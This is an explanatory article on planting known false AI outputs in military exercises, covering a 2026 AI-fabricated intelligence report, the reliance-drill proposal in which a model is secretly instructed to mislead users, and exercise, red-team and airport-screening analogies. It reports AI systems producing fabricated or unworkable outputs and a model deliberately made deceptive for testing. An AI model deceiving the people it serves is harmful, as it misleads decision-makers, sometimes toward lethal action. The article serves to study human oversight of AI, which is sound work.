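# Planting false AI outputs in military exercises to measure whether staffs catch them

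## What does it mean to plant fabrications in a military exercise?

A planted-error test measures whether a military headquarters notices false information from an AI system. Test designers insert known errors, called plants, into summaries, estimates or draft plans written by a language model. They give these texts to officers during an exercise and record who objects and when. Armed forces have tried language models in exercises, but no published exercise appears to have planted errors in the outputs and reported how many the officers caught. Much of the subject therefore still consists of proposals or inferences from other fields.

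An incident from the spring of 2026 shows why a military might want such a test. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials dug deeper "only just before the planned operation", according to the passage of CNN's story reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that a special operations analyst had written the report with AI help, and that the analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

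Accounts differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the special operations command. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credits officials, as CNN does. Both articles retell CNN's story, so CNN's wording is the better guide. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

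How the error spread matters as much as the error itself. According to ynet's retelling in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and gave the wrong answer. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government one. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this answer up in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it out. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) points out that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

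The episode leaves open whether human checking works. A catch rate is the share of errors that people catch before a stated point, and here both the number caught and the total are uncertain. The error counts as a miss if the stated point is the release of the report, but as a catch if it is the boarding. Nobody outside the military knows how many other false statements passed through the same headquarters that spring. Even if this error counts as a catch, the staff's catch rate could be 100 per cent if there were no others, or 5 per cent if nineteen others went through. Three senior Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to find out whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting went undisclosed, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Even a thorough investigation would struggle to count errors that nobody noticed. Planting errors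 in an exercise avoids this problem because the designers know how many they put in.

### From a model's draft to a commander's decision

A staff is the group of officers and specialists who gather information and plan for a commander. Intelligence officers estimate what the enemy has and may do, operations planners work out possible courses of action, and logisticians calculate whether there is enough fuel and ammunition for each. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes the orders.

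Suppose an analyst pastes forty field reports into a language model and asks for a one-page summary. A supervisor reads the page, a planner copies two sentences from it into an estimate, and a briefer puts one of them on a slide. By the time the commander sees that sentence, there may be no sign that a model wrote it. The analyst is often the only person who has had the reports and the summary open at the same time. Everyone after the analyst can still ask whether the claim is plausible or where it came from, but to check it they have to trace it back through the earlier documents, usually with a deadline coming. The staff's check is meant to stop a false statement before somebody acts on it, and each handover makes that harder.

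Language models put false statements into such drafts because they build text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what is already there. Source documents in the prompt make faithful continuations more likely, but the basic process has no separate step that checks the finished sentence against them. Where the documents are ambiguous or lack the needed information, the model can fill the gap with a plausible detail. Training that rewards confident answers over admissions of ignorance makes this worse. The result is a fabrication, meaning a statement that the model's sources do not support but that the output presents as fact. It reads as smoothly as the true sentences around it.

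An AI output can be wrong without being fabricated. The senators' letter also cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike at Minab, Iran. If a model accurately reproduces an old map, an officer who compares the output with that map will find no discrepancy. The officer would have to check the map's age to catch the error, so a test built around fabrications would not measure whether staffs catch errors of this kind.

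Asking officers whether they check AI outputs may not reveal whether they catch false ones. In the experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that did not show. Participants were often highly confident while they missed the hidden defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some misread evidence of the defect. The participants were supervising a coding agent, not reading intelligence as staff officers do, so the study doesn't establish how often a headquarters would catch false outputs. It does suggest that officers' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring that rate.

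### Where the planting would happen

Three kinds of event could host such a test. One is a wargame, which explores decisions by putting people in the role of decision-makers in a fictional conflict, usually against a live opponent, and letting their choices shape what happens next. That freedom makes it hard to measure how many fabrications the players catch. If they abandon the northern route on the first morning, for example, nobody may ever read a false sentence about the northern bridge. Two plays of the same game can also diverge so far that their results are hard to compare.

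A command-post exercise is more tightly controlled. Headquarters work through a simulated operation without troops in the field, and a schedule sets much of what reaches them. The organisers can make sure that a particular summary reaches a particular desk at a set time. They can also run the same scenario with another headquarters, though the two staffs will differ in experience and make different choices. But the exercise is mainly for training, and a commander with three days to prepare a staff for deployment may not want to use one of them to collect measurements for someone else.

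Evaluators hold a test event to measure something, such as a new software tool or a checking procedure. They can keep the task, documents and time limit the same and give twenty teams in turn the same planted error. Test events are the most repeatable of the three settings but usually the least like a working headquarters.

Each setting needs a team that runs the scenario, knows the truth about it and feeds events to the participants. In military exercises this team is called exercise control, and the scripted events and messages it sends are called injects. For example, it might report that a bridge has collapsed, to see how the planners reroute a convoy.

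A plant can reach the staff the same way, but they should reject it because it is false even inside the scenario, where the collapsed bridge is true and should be believed. So exercise control has to make sure the staff can get at evidence that contradicts the plant. If a field report in the staff's files lists 12 trucks crossing a river and the altered AI summary lists 21 tanks, an officer who opens the report can see the discrepancy. If no such report exists, a missed plant reveals very little about how well the staff checks. Deception by the simulated enemy is a third case, in which the source itself is false and the model may have summarised it perfectly.

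A live model will also make its own mistakes, or organic errors, during the exercise. Exercise control has no list of these in advance. An officer who flags one has done the job properly, even though it is not among the errors the designers planted.

### The reliance drill

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a published plan for planting fabrications. It proposes that organisations secretly worsen the AI advice their people receive and see whether anyone rejects it, much as companies test employees with fake scam emails.

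Hunter and colleagues define a user as over-reliant when the user tries to follow AI advice "for a problem that they would solve more effectively on their own". A reliance drill deliberately makes a real AI system less effective to expose that behaviour. An investigator can edit the model's answers by hand or give the model a hidden instruction to mislead. Hunter and colleagues demonstrate the second method on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with a multiple-choice question about a patient's heart sounds. With the instruction, the model named the wrong condition and gave a short, convincing explanation. It typically answered correctly without the instruction.

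The procedure has five steps:

1. Investigators decide how to impair the AI. The mistake can't be too obvious, but it has to matter. Where people could do the task perfectly given time, and any slip ruins it, a small error is enough. Where speed counts too, investigators have to judge how inaccurate the advice must be before its quickness stops making up for it. If they can't name a threshold, they can use mistakes of varying severity and see which ones go unnoticed.
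2. They assess the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic behaviour and the greatest chance of real harm. Time pressure, irreversible decisions and a lack of fail-safes all argue for a separate testing environment. In less extreme workplaces, a manager might time drills to avoid emergencies, or let some users suspend them.
3. They run the drill. In a worked example about doctors who send AI-drafted emails to patients, roughly one email in a thousand would contain a planted medical error, and the system could block sending while the drill was on.
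4. They look for collateral harm. That includes any faulty advice a user acted on, but also anxiety, lower morale, excessive distrust of the AI, and users who switch to unmonitored chatbots to escape the drills. A debrief afterwards should address these.
5. They correct over-reliance, first with a warning and then, if needed, with a course that teaches habits such as using checklists. If many people fail, the organisation might redesign the decision process or, at the extreme, remove the AI.

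A short appendix applies this to the military through a hypothetical scenario. Command-and-control operators watch for hostile activity while an AI system sifts satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance and alerts them to threats. The planted mistakes would range from slightly overemphasizing a harmless signal to errors that could be lethal. Operators would have to find them by comparing the AI's conclusions with the other data, during a session long enough to make it hard to stay vigilant. The debrief would direct them to mental health support. If many operators failed in the same way, the military might require a checklist for reviewing the AI's threat analysis. An operator watching for alerts does a rather different job from a staff that spends two days on a plan.

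Hunter and colleagues hold that in some workplaces the risk of planting false outputs during real work is always too high, and that drills for such work should take place only in a dedicated training environment. Their main example is nuclear command and control, and they apply the same rule to the military operators they discuss. A military exercise fits this rule well, provided that the false text stays inside the exercise.

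### Over-reliance and missed errors

Under the definition of over-reliance, an officer who accepts a false statement is over-reliant only if the officer would have done better alone. The drill doesn't record how officers would have done alone. Officers pass if they report every planted mistake and fail if they miss one. Hunter and colleagues are careful to describe those who fail as "potentially" over-reliant.

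The number of officers who miss a planted error can be much larger than the number who over-rely on the AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 officers have to identify a ship's cargo from a file of reports. Working alone, 70 would get it right. With a false AI summary on top of the file, only 40 do, so 60 are counted as missing the error. But 30 officers would have got it wrong anyway, so the summary lowered the number of correct answers by 30. If false advice never leads anyone to a right answer they would otherwise have missed, then exactly 30 officers were over-reliant, meaning that they got the answer wrong with the summary but would have got it right without it. Nobody can tell from the scores which 30 they were, because each officer can attempt the problem for the first time only once, either with the summary or without it.

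Which number matters depends on the decision. A commander about to sign an order cares about all 60, because the order is wrong even if the staff would have made the same mistake without the AI. Someone deciding whether the staff should have the AI tool needs to compare unaided work with work that uses the tool, both when its output is ordinary and when it is sabotaged.

Hunter and colleagues sketch a trial to learn whether drills change behaviour, which would also supply an unaided baseline. At least 150 or so medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, a second would get AI advice on each question, and a third would get the same advice but with deliberate errors on one or two unmarked questions, and feedback straight after each error. Researchers would count the questions on which the unaided group beat each of the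 other two. If the drilled group had fewer of these than the group with ordinary AI advice, the drill would seem to have reduced over-reliance.

Hunter and colleagues posted the proposal in September 2024 and last revised it that November. Nobody appears to have run the trial. Its one or two altered questions per student would give only a rough idea of how often students catch false advice, and the result might not apply to officers.

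The trial would also compare the overall scores of the two groups with AI, in case the drill had made students too suspicious. A pass mark based only on planted mistakes can't detect this, since an officer who rejects everything the model writes will always pass. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, concludes that a test has to measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. For a planted-error exercise, that means including passages that the designers have checked and know to be correct, and counting how many of them the staff wrongly marks as errors.

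## What have armed forces tried so far?

No armed force appears to have published a catch rate for planted language-model errors, so the evidence has to come from related cases. Calculating a catch rate requires a list of the errors and a record of who objected to each. A course for US Marines has the list, and several wargames have produced accounts of officers who objected or took too long to object. The Pentagon's test office has come closest to having both, though it wasn't testing AI text. It spent two decades putting simulated cyber-attacks into major exercises and recording what the defenders noticed.

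### A classroom exercise with an answer key

The Red Pen Review is a short exercise in an AI course that a US Marine instructor has put online. Halfway through the first class, the instructor posts three AI-generated documents in the group's chat: a recommendation for a medal, a procedure for Marines checking in to or out of a unit, and a report on a training event. Students get ten minutes to mark them up alone, using six questions such as whether each cited order exists and whether they would sign the document. The instructor then asks for a show of hands on particular faults before revealing the answers.

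The answer key lists 13 planted faults. The medal recommendation cites "MARADMIN 045/26", which follows the format of a real Marine Corps administrative message but doesn't exist. It also credits the candidate, without a source, with a 47 per cent reduction in equipment problems. The check-in procedure cites a real order with the wrong revision letter, so a student who looks up only the order's number will find it and may move on. The same document leaves out the medical, dental and finance offices that most units require new arrivals to visit. Students have to know how checking in works to find that fault, because looking up a reference won't reveal it, which is why the instructor's notes rank missing steps as the most dangerous kind of error.

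Some of the 13 faults aren't fabrications. Words like "tireless" and "unparalleled" make the medal recommendation worse without making it false, and the training report's recommendations just repeat its observations. Measuring a catch rate for false statements would require scoring these faults separately.

Nobody has published any scores. According to the instructor's notes, most classes catch either an invented form number or the missing offices, but not both. This impression isn't based on counts. A show of hands is also a poor record, because a student who missed the invented message can raise a hand along with everyone else.

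Even careful scores from the class would be hard to apply to a headquarters. The students know that the documents contain errors, and they have a rule of thumb that finding three or four per document is a good result. An officer reading a summary in a command post gets no such hint and has other work to do, so the officer would probably catch fewer errors.

The exercise's answer key also lists what is right in each document, such as a 72-hour reporting window in the check-in procedure, and the worksheet has a space for correct passages. An instructor could use these to count false alarms, which a proper test would need to do, with very little extra effort.

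### The plan that "the machine said" was fine

On 18 July 2025, a model gave a team of players at the US Army War College a bad plan that nobody had planted. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the episode. The team was playing a game about the Pacific as part of a course for officers on theatre army staffs. It had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the players from using Donovan at first because of what earlier experiments had shown. The players asked it for a solution as soon as they were free to use it.

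Donovan's plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits. The team realised thirty minutes into play that this made the plan unworkable. One member still deferred to it: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in adjusting.

Wilcox and Metcalf see two biases at work. Anchoring means that the first suggestion people hear limits what they consider afterwards, and automation bias is a tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. The player's remark fits automation bias well. But Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". The example comes from one team on one day, and they give no comparison with a team that planned the same operation unaided. Officers also overlook resource limits when they plan without a model.

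The thirty minutes also don't quite measure how long the team took to catch the error. That measurement would start when the plan first appeared on a player's screen, but the published account counts from the start of play. It is also unclear whether somebody checked the plan or the team ran into the shortage as the game went on. In a real operation, a staff might run into the shortage only after the commander had signed the order.

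Wilcox and Metcalf describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists in training drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students left Taiwan out of their proposals and so did the AI model, as the lead facilitator pointed out at the end. Comparing the model's output with its sources wouldn't have exposed the gap, because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan.

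One recommendation is to make models fail in training before planners rely on them in operations, so that officers see the limits for themselves. This could be good teaching, but it wouldn't by itself measure how often staffs catch false outputs.

### Attack plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has published numbers on the plans produced in its experiments, but not on the people checking them. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, DASH-2, crews had to find ways to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, six industry teams and one Air Force team watched human crews at work, built AI tools to help them, and then pitted crews with the tools against crews without them.

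Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold. Some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked, and Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to write their software, and Claude expected later versions to do better.

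Breaking Defense didn't report how many plans failed, who judged them or what standard the judges applied. The crew may have found the bad sensor choices during the exercise, or an expert may have found them later, reviewing the plans without time pressure. Only detection by the crew would help show whether staffs catch errors.

The speed creates a problem for whoever checks the plans. If a planner needs two minutes to vet each one, ten plans take 20 minutes, longer than the human crews took to write three from scratch. Claude wanted a person to keep checking that the plans were viable "for the foreseeable future", but the published results don't show how well anyone did that at this pace.

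AI tools did much better in DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship, as did AI tools from six companies. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the human plans. The humans took about 19 minutes, and the AI tools were up to 90 per cent faster.

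Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiment, gave many caveats. The organisers had chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. Everyone got about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the human participants often forgot or misremembered the contents. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and reworked every spreadsheet so its software could use them. None of the six tools was ready for operational use.

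Ohlund also said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations", the usual word for fabrications by a language model. There may have been none, but unless someone plants some, observers can't tell whether the model made none or they missed them. People whose own plans failed about half the time might well struggle to vet a machine's plans under the same pressure. The published scores don't include how often operators accepted the bad plans that made up 3 per cent of the best tool's output.

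DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) reports on another Pentagon project, a pilot in which the Chief Digital and AI Office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence deliberately looked for errors in three well-known language models. They tested the models in two medical uses and found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities. This helps show what can go wrong with a model, but a doctor who is busy with a patient and has no reason to suspect the output might notice far fewer of those problems.

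### Corrections at the Army's staff college

Instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers for staff work, have gone further than most in giving their students AI. On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers played out their plans for a Pacific campaign against a peer enemy, with a language-model agent as umpire. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports that the officers entered their moves in a spreadsheet and the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on what happened, including losses, fuel stocks and new intelligence. The officers then held a "validation huddle" of 60 to 90 seconds to question the agent and correct its results before starting the next turn.

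The officers adjusted loss estimates that were too optimistic, raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated its missile salvoes, and stopped supply units from moving without orders. They could check the agent's results against independent tables of missile hit probabilities. On the sixth turn, the agent flagged a fuel shortage that the supply officers had missed.

Nobody reported how many corrections the officers made, although the same article gives other figures. The groups got through nine turns in under three hours, while teams without AI managed one or two, and they identified 40 per cent more risks and alternative courses of events. A count of corrections would have been useful, but calculating a catch rate would also require the total number of errors. Several participants also wrote the article, so they were well placed to notice the corrections that worked but not the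 errors that everybody missed. They also want AI wargaming to become the default at the college.

The 90-second huddles look short for checking these reports. An officer would have to read more than 500 words a minute, about twice a normal reading speed, to finish even the shortest one in that time. The officers may have divided the text between them or read it before the huddle began, since each turn lasted 15 to 25 minutes and left some time outside the huddle. Ninety seconds is enough to spot an implausible loss figure but probably not enough to trace every figure back to a table.

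Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a larger exercise at the college, held over two weeks in the 2025 school year. In it, 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division, and the model played the corps headquarters above them. The model supplied reports of damage to the enemy, intelligence updates and new tasks, much of what exercise control would normally write. The human control team for this part was one medical service officer with limited experience of targeting.

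That arrangement makes it hard to say what counts as an error. If the model invents a rocket battery near the river crossing, the battery may become part of the scenario, and the students are right to plan around it. They could object only if the invention contradicted something already established, such as a report from the day before that they had destroyed the same battery. The instructors also gave the model its own earlier summaries for reference, so an invention from the first day could reappear as background on the third.

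The model's intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, while those from earlier classes rarely exceeded three. The article warns that models can produce false but plausible damage reports and that officers under time pressure may accept them uncritically. But it doesn't mention any student catching a false report, or any attempt to record such catches.

A brigade staff wrote for the Modern War Institute about feeding a division's order into an AI tool that pulled out tasks, constraints and deadlines. The staff sent its own warning order to its battalions within an hour. It found the tool faster and less error-prone than scanning by hand, but officers still had to validate the output. A unit that validates output every time could log what its officers reject and why. The log would at least record the errors the tool made on its own and officers caught, and a test with planted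 errors could supplement it.

### Simulated cyber-attacks in real exercises

The Pentagon has a much longer record of planting hidden problems in exercises when the problem is a hacker. In fiscal 2003 Congress told the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that oversees realistic testing of US weapons, to use major exercises to assess how well commands protect their information. An early DOT&E report put planned spending at $156 million through fiscal 2009.

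Each assessment relies on a red team, a group of hackers who play the enemy. The red team agrees on ground rules with the command and then tries to break into its working networks, sometimes long before the exercise starts. Once inside, it steals plans or, if the command running the exercise allows it, disrupts systems. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 describes how specialists work out what each attack would do to the mission, so that exercise control can write the effect into the scenario. Assessors track how quickly the defenders detect the attack and how they respond. Afterwards they explain how the red team got in, help fix the weakness, and return later to check that the fix worked.

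This is close to the structure a planted-error test would need. The red team knows what it did and when, so assessors can compare its log with what the defenders reported. The assessment also takes place inside an exercise that someone else pays for. DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity* gives the cost of an assessment as $400,000 to $800,000, against $8 million to $18 million for a large exercise. Across the year, the programme cost about 3 per cent of what the Pentagon spent on exercises. A planted-error test wouldn't need hackers, but it would need people to plan, observe and write it up, so these figures are only a rough guide to its cost.

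In an exercise called Turbo Challenge 14, US Transportation Command's defenders and ordinary users kept a moderately skilled red team from affecting missions. DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity* called this one of the few times that a command had quickly detected and stopped such an attack. A year later, DOT&E's *FY15 Cybersecurity* still found "low detection rates".

Defenders then became more likely to notice red teams over the three years from fiscal 2014, according to DOT&E's *FY17 Cybersecurity*. But DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for fiscal 2018, which drew on four years of exercises, found that they needed to handle reported incidents faster and more accurately. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* reports "very few instances" of rapid detection followed by an effective response. A headquarters that finds a false sentence only after issuing the order has much the same problem.

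These public reports show the direction of change in detection rates but not the rates themselves. The detailed results are in classified reports to each command, so an outsider can't tell whether "low" means 5 per cent or 30. DOT&E also found that skills in several red teams had declined so far that it could no longer use those teams effectively, so some of the improvement in detection could reflect easier attacks.

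In fiscal 2017, DOT&E found that defenders detected red teams far more often when the attackers had to bring in unauthorised tools than when they used software already on the network and so looked like ordinary administrators. This may carry over to AI text, where a fabrication that blends into a model's summary would also be harder to spot. The analogy suggests that a test with obvious errors would overstate how well staffs catch fabrications. DOT&E also found that the successful defences were on small networks, typically with at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. The amount of text per checker probably matters too.

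### Did anyone notice altered data?

Red teams mostly broke in and copied information, which leaves the staff's picture of the battle intact. They rarely altered what people saw, which is closer to planting a false AI output. DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)* for fiscal 2013 found that exercise authorities seldom permitted manipulated conditions. DOT&E therefore backed a separate test network where red teams could attack a copy of the common operating picture, the shared map of friendly and enemy forces.

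In fiscal 2014, several exercises allowed some manipulation of data. DOT&E welcomed the change but published nothing about who noticed the altered data or how long it took them.

The best case comes from an exercise in fiscal 2015, when an operator noticed an unusual change on a display of the battle. The operator reported it while correcting the errors and quickly told the network defenders, who stopped the attack. So a person doing ordinary work in an exercise can catch false data and set off the right response. But DOT&E presented this as an example of good teamwork and didn't report how many operators had failed to notice altered displays. The operator could also compare the display with how it looked a moment earlier, while someone reading a new AI summary has no earlier version to check it against.

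Later work involved aircraft. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 describes a study of how missions are affected when the transponder messages that identify friendly aircraft become unreliable. The study used data from the exercise Northern Edge 2021. As part of the same effort, an Air Force centre demonstrated what an enemy could achieve by manipulating those messages. By fiscal 2023, according to DOT&E, the programme had tools to insert such effects safely into aircraft flying in exercises. Neither report gives a figure for how often crews recognised false information.

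### Why exercise authorities held back

In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered commands to hold their major exercises under realistic cyber conditions. They had three years to show that they could still carry out their critical missions under those conditions. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for fiscal 2016 reports that commands fell short because they didn't treat cyber defence as a training goal of the exercises. They let the red teams in but kept the attacks within tight limits. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta repeated the order in 2012, but budget cuts then shrank or cancelled many of the exercises.

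The commands had reasons to be cautious. Exercise authorities told DOT&E they feared that cyber-attacks would distract from a major exercise's many training objectives or make some of them impossible. DOT&E pointed out that a five-day exercise is barely long enough to confirm that a force can do its basic job. If a red team takes down the planning network on the second day, several hundred people may lose the training they travelled for. The attacks also took place on working networks, where a mistake could affect real operations or people's safety.

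A common compromise was to let the red team steal information but not use it. The simulated enemy might have a convoy's route but not be allowed to ambush the convoy. This protected the training schedule, and assessors could still see whether anyone detected the theft, but the staff never had to deal with the consequences. DOT&E concluded that troops and leaders came away with a "false sense of confidence".

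Ten years after Mullen's order, exercises still put training objectives ahead of demanding cyberattacks. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 found that most exercise authorities allowed some cyber adversary, but seldom one whose attacks would put leaders and operators under real stress. As a result, even after hundreds of assessments, DOT&E had only limited data on whether forces could carry out their missions under a serious attack.

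Planted AI errors would meet some of the same resistance. They don't threaten a working network if the false text stays inside the exercise, which removes one objection. But a plant that nobody catches can send a simulated brigade to the wrong river, and everyone who was supposed to practise the crossing then misses that training. A commander could reasonably refuse it for the same reason that commanders refused the cyber-attacks. DOT&E's remedy was to make fighting through a cyber-attack a training objective of every major exercise, so that time spent on it would no longer count as lost. The equivalent here would be to make checking AI output a training objective.

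By fiscal 2023, several commands, led by US Indo-Pacific Command, had begun to replace training exercises with more realistic "mission rehearsals", which gave red teams more freedom. DOT&E was also preparing to assess AI systems. It had held the first of a series of tabletop exercises on one such technology and was working out what tools red teams would need to attack AI. These preparations dealt with whether an enemy could compromise the system. An enemy who did so could make a model give false statements to a staff, and assessors would then need to know whether the staff noticed.

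## What have airports and companies learned from planting fakes?

Airports add fake weapons to the X-ray images of real luggage, and companies send their own employees fake scam emails. Unlike most of the military cases, these programmes measure how often people catch the fakes. The airport research is most useful for judging how far to trust such a catch rate. The phishing research has more evidence on how much the rate depends on the difficulty of the fakes and on whether people improve.

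### A gun that isn't in the bag

Airport security officers called screeners inspect X-ray images of bags and decide which bags to search. Threat image projection is software in the X-ray machine that takes an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and merges it into the image of a passenger's bag at a random position. The screener gets no warning that the image contains a fake.

A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the weapon is a fake it added. If it is, the machine removes the fake and the screener inspects the bag again, because the passenger could be carrying a real weapon too. If it isn't, officers search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. A screener who misses a fake gets a message saying so. The machine logs every result.

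Airports plant fakes partly to keep screeners alert, since people tend to overlook things that rarely appear. They also use the log to calculate each screener's hit rate, the share of fakes caught. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold need extra training, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The scores should be accurate if they have these consequences, but there had been little research on whether they were.

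### A million fakes at one airport

Buser and colleagues analysed four years of cabin-baggage records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1,199,838 fakes. The machines added a fake to 2.9 per cent of bags.

Buser and colleagues first had to establish reliability, meaning whether a screener who scores well on one set of fakes also scores well on another. They repeatedly split each screener's fakes into two random halves and compared the two hit rates across all the screeners. Reliability is 0 if the differences between people's scores are entirely due to luck and 1 if luck plays no part. A common minimum is 0.7, but guides to testing recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone.

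About 100 fakes per screener were enough for 0.7, as long as screeners missed more than a tenth of them. The number needed for 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 fakes per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when no screener saw that many.

As screeners caught more of the fakes, it took more fakes to tell the screeners apart, because most scores bunched together near the top as the average hit rate passed 90 per cent. The data couldn't show whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They may have seen many of the images before, since the airport was only sure to replace a tenth of its library each year.

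Low reliability isn't always a problem. If every screener catches about 95 fakes in 100, the scores are nearly useless for ranking screeners but still give a good estimate of how many fakes the whole group catches. A commander who wants to assess a staff rather than individual officers needs the group estimate.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong skill, such as the ability to recognise fakes. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport packed real prohibited items in their baggage and tried to get them past the screeners. The screeners found 79 per cent of the items.

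Screeners who caught more of the fakes also did better on covert tests with real items. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in the hit rate on fakes multiplied the odds of passing a covert test by about 1.46 (the paper's text gives 1.48 and its table 1.46). The average pass rate was 79 per cent, so a screener one standard deviation above average would pass roughly 85 per cent of the time, and one the same distance below would pass 72 per cent. Scores on the fakes therefore help predict performance on real items, but even the better screener would still fail about 15 per cent of covert tests.

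The difficulty of the covert test mattered a lot more. Screeners' odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of their odds in the easiest. This gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the airport's team reviewed each test's difficulty afterwards, when it presumably knew whether the screener had found the item.

Buser and colleagues say the hit rate predicts the covert tests, but they averaged each screener's results over the six months before and the six months after each test. This shows that the two scores are correlated, which is a bit weaker than showing that an airport could have forecast the result. They also report that an earlier study by other researchers found a moderate correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

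A bigger gap is the lack of data on false alarms. A screener who presses the button at the slightest doubt will catch more fakes and more real weapons without being better at recognizing either. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains that a hit rate always mixes the ability to detect a weapon with readiness to raise an alarm. The airport's machines couldn't separate the two, because screeners also stop bags for reasons unrelated to weapons, such as a large bottle of water. Caution could therefore explain some of the link between screeners' results on the fakes and on the covert tests.

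### Fakes that look fake

Screeners sometimes recognise a projected weapon because the image looks wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport to find out how often this might happen. At least 12 screeners rated each image.

They judged that 24 per cent of the images had artefacts, meaning visible flaws in how the software had merged the weapon with the bag. A bomb might pass through the heel of a shoe, or float at an odd angle above a laptop. In 26 per cent, the scene was implausible. For example, a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Many images had both problems, so 34 per cent had at least one.

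Most of the problems came from trays of loose items like shoes and jackets. An artefact or an implausible scene appeared in 65 per cent of the tray images, against 8 per cent of those where the software put the weapon in a bag. A weapon could plausibly be in many places in a cluttered bag, and an X-ray often doesn't show which object is on top.

Unrealistic fakes probably make the measured hit rate too high. Suppose, as an invented example, that screeners catch every unrealistic fake and 80 per cent of the realistic ones. If a third of the fakes are unrealistic, the measured hit rate will be about 87 per cent, even though screeners catch only 80 per cent of well-hidden weapons. Buser and colleagues found a higher hit rate for fakes than for the real items in the covert tests, which fits this explanation. The testers may also have hidden their items better.

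Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the scores still work for comparing screeners with each other. This is reasonable if everybody benefits equally from the bad images, but not if some screeners have learned to look for artefacts, because they would move up the ranking without getting any better at finding weapons. The ratings also miss flaws that affect people without their noticing, and screeners so rarely see a real bomb that they may not know what one should look like.

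Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared two systems that test airport screeners with fake threats. The system for cabin bags, which added images of weapons to X-rays, produced unreliable scores. No reliability estimate exceeded 0.58, even with months of data on 333 screeners. For hold luggage, reliability reached 0.70 with one month of data on 74 screeners and 0.94 with sixteen months.

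Hold-luggage screeners often work out of sight of the passengers, so the machine can show them a stored image of an entire bag. Police experts chose 64 bombs to represent different types, and each one appeared in eight bags of varying difficulty. The cabin system inserted fake weapons anywhere in whichever bag was being screened, and screeners caught nearly all of them. The hold images were both harder and better controlled, so comparing the two systems can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of control.

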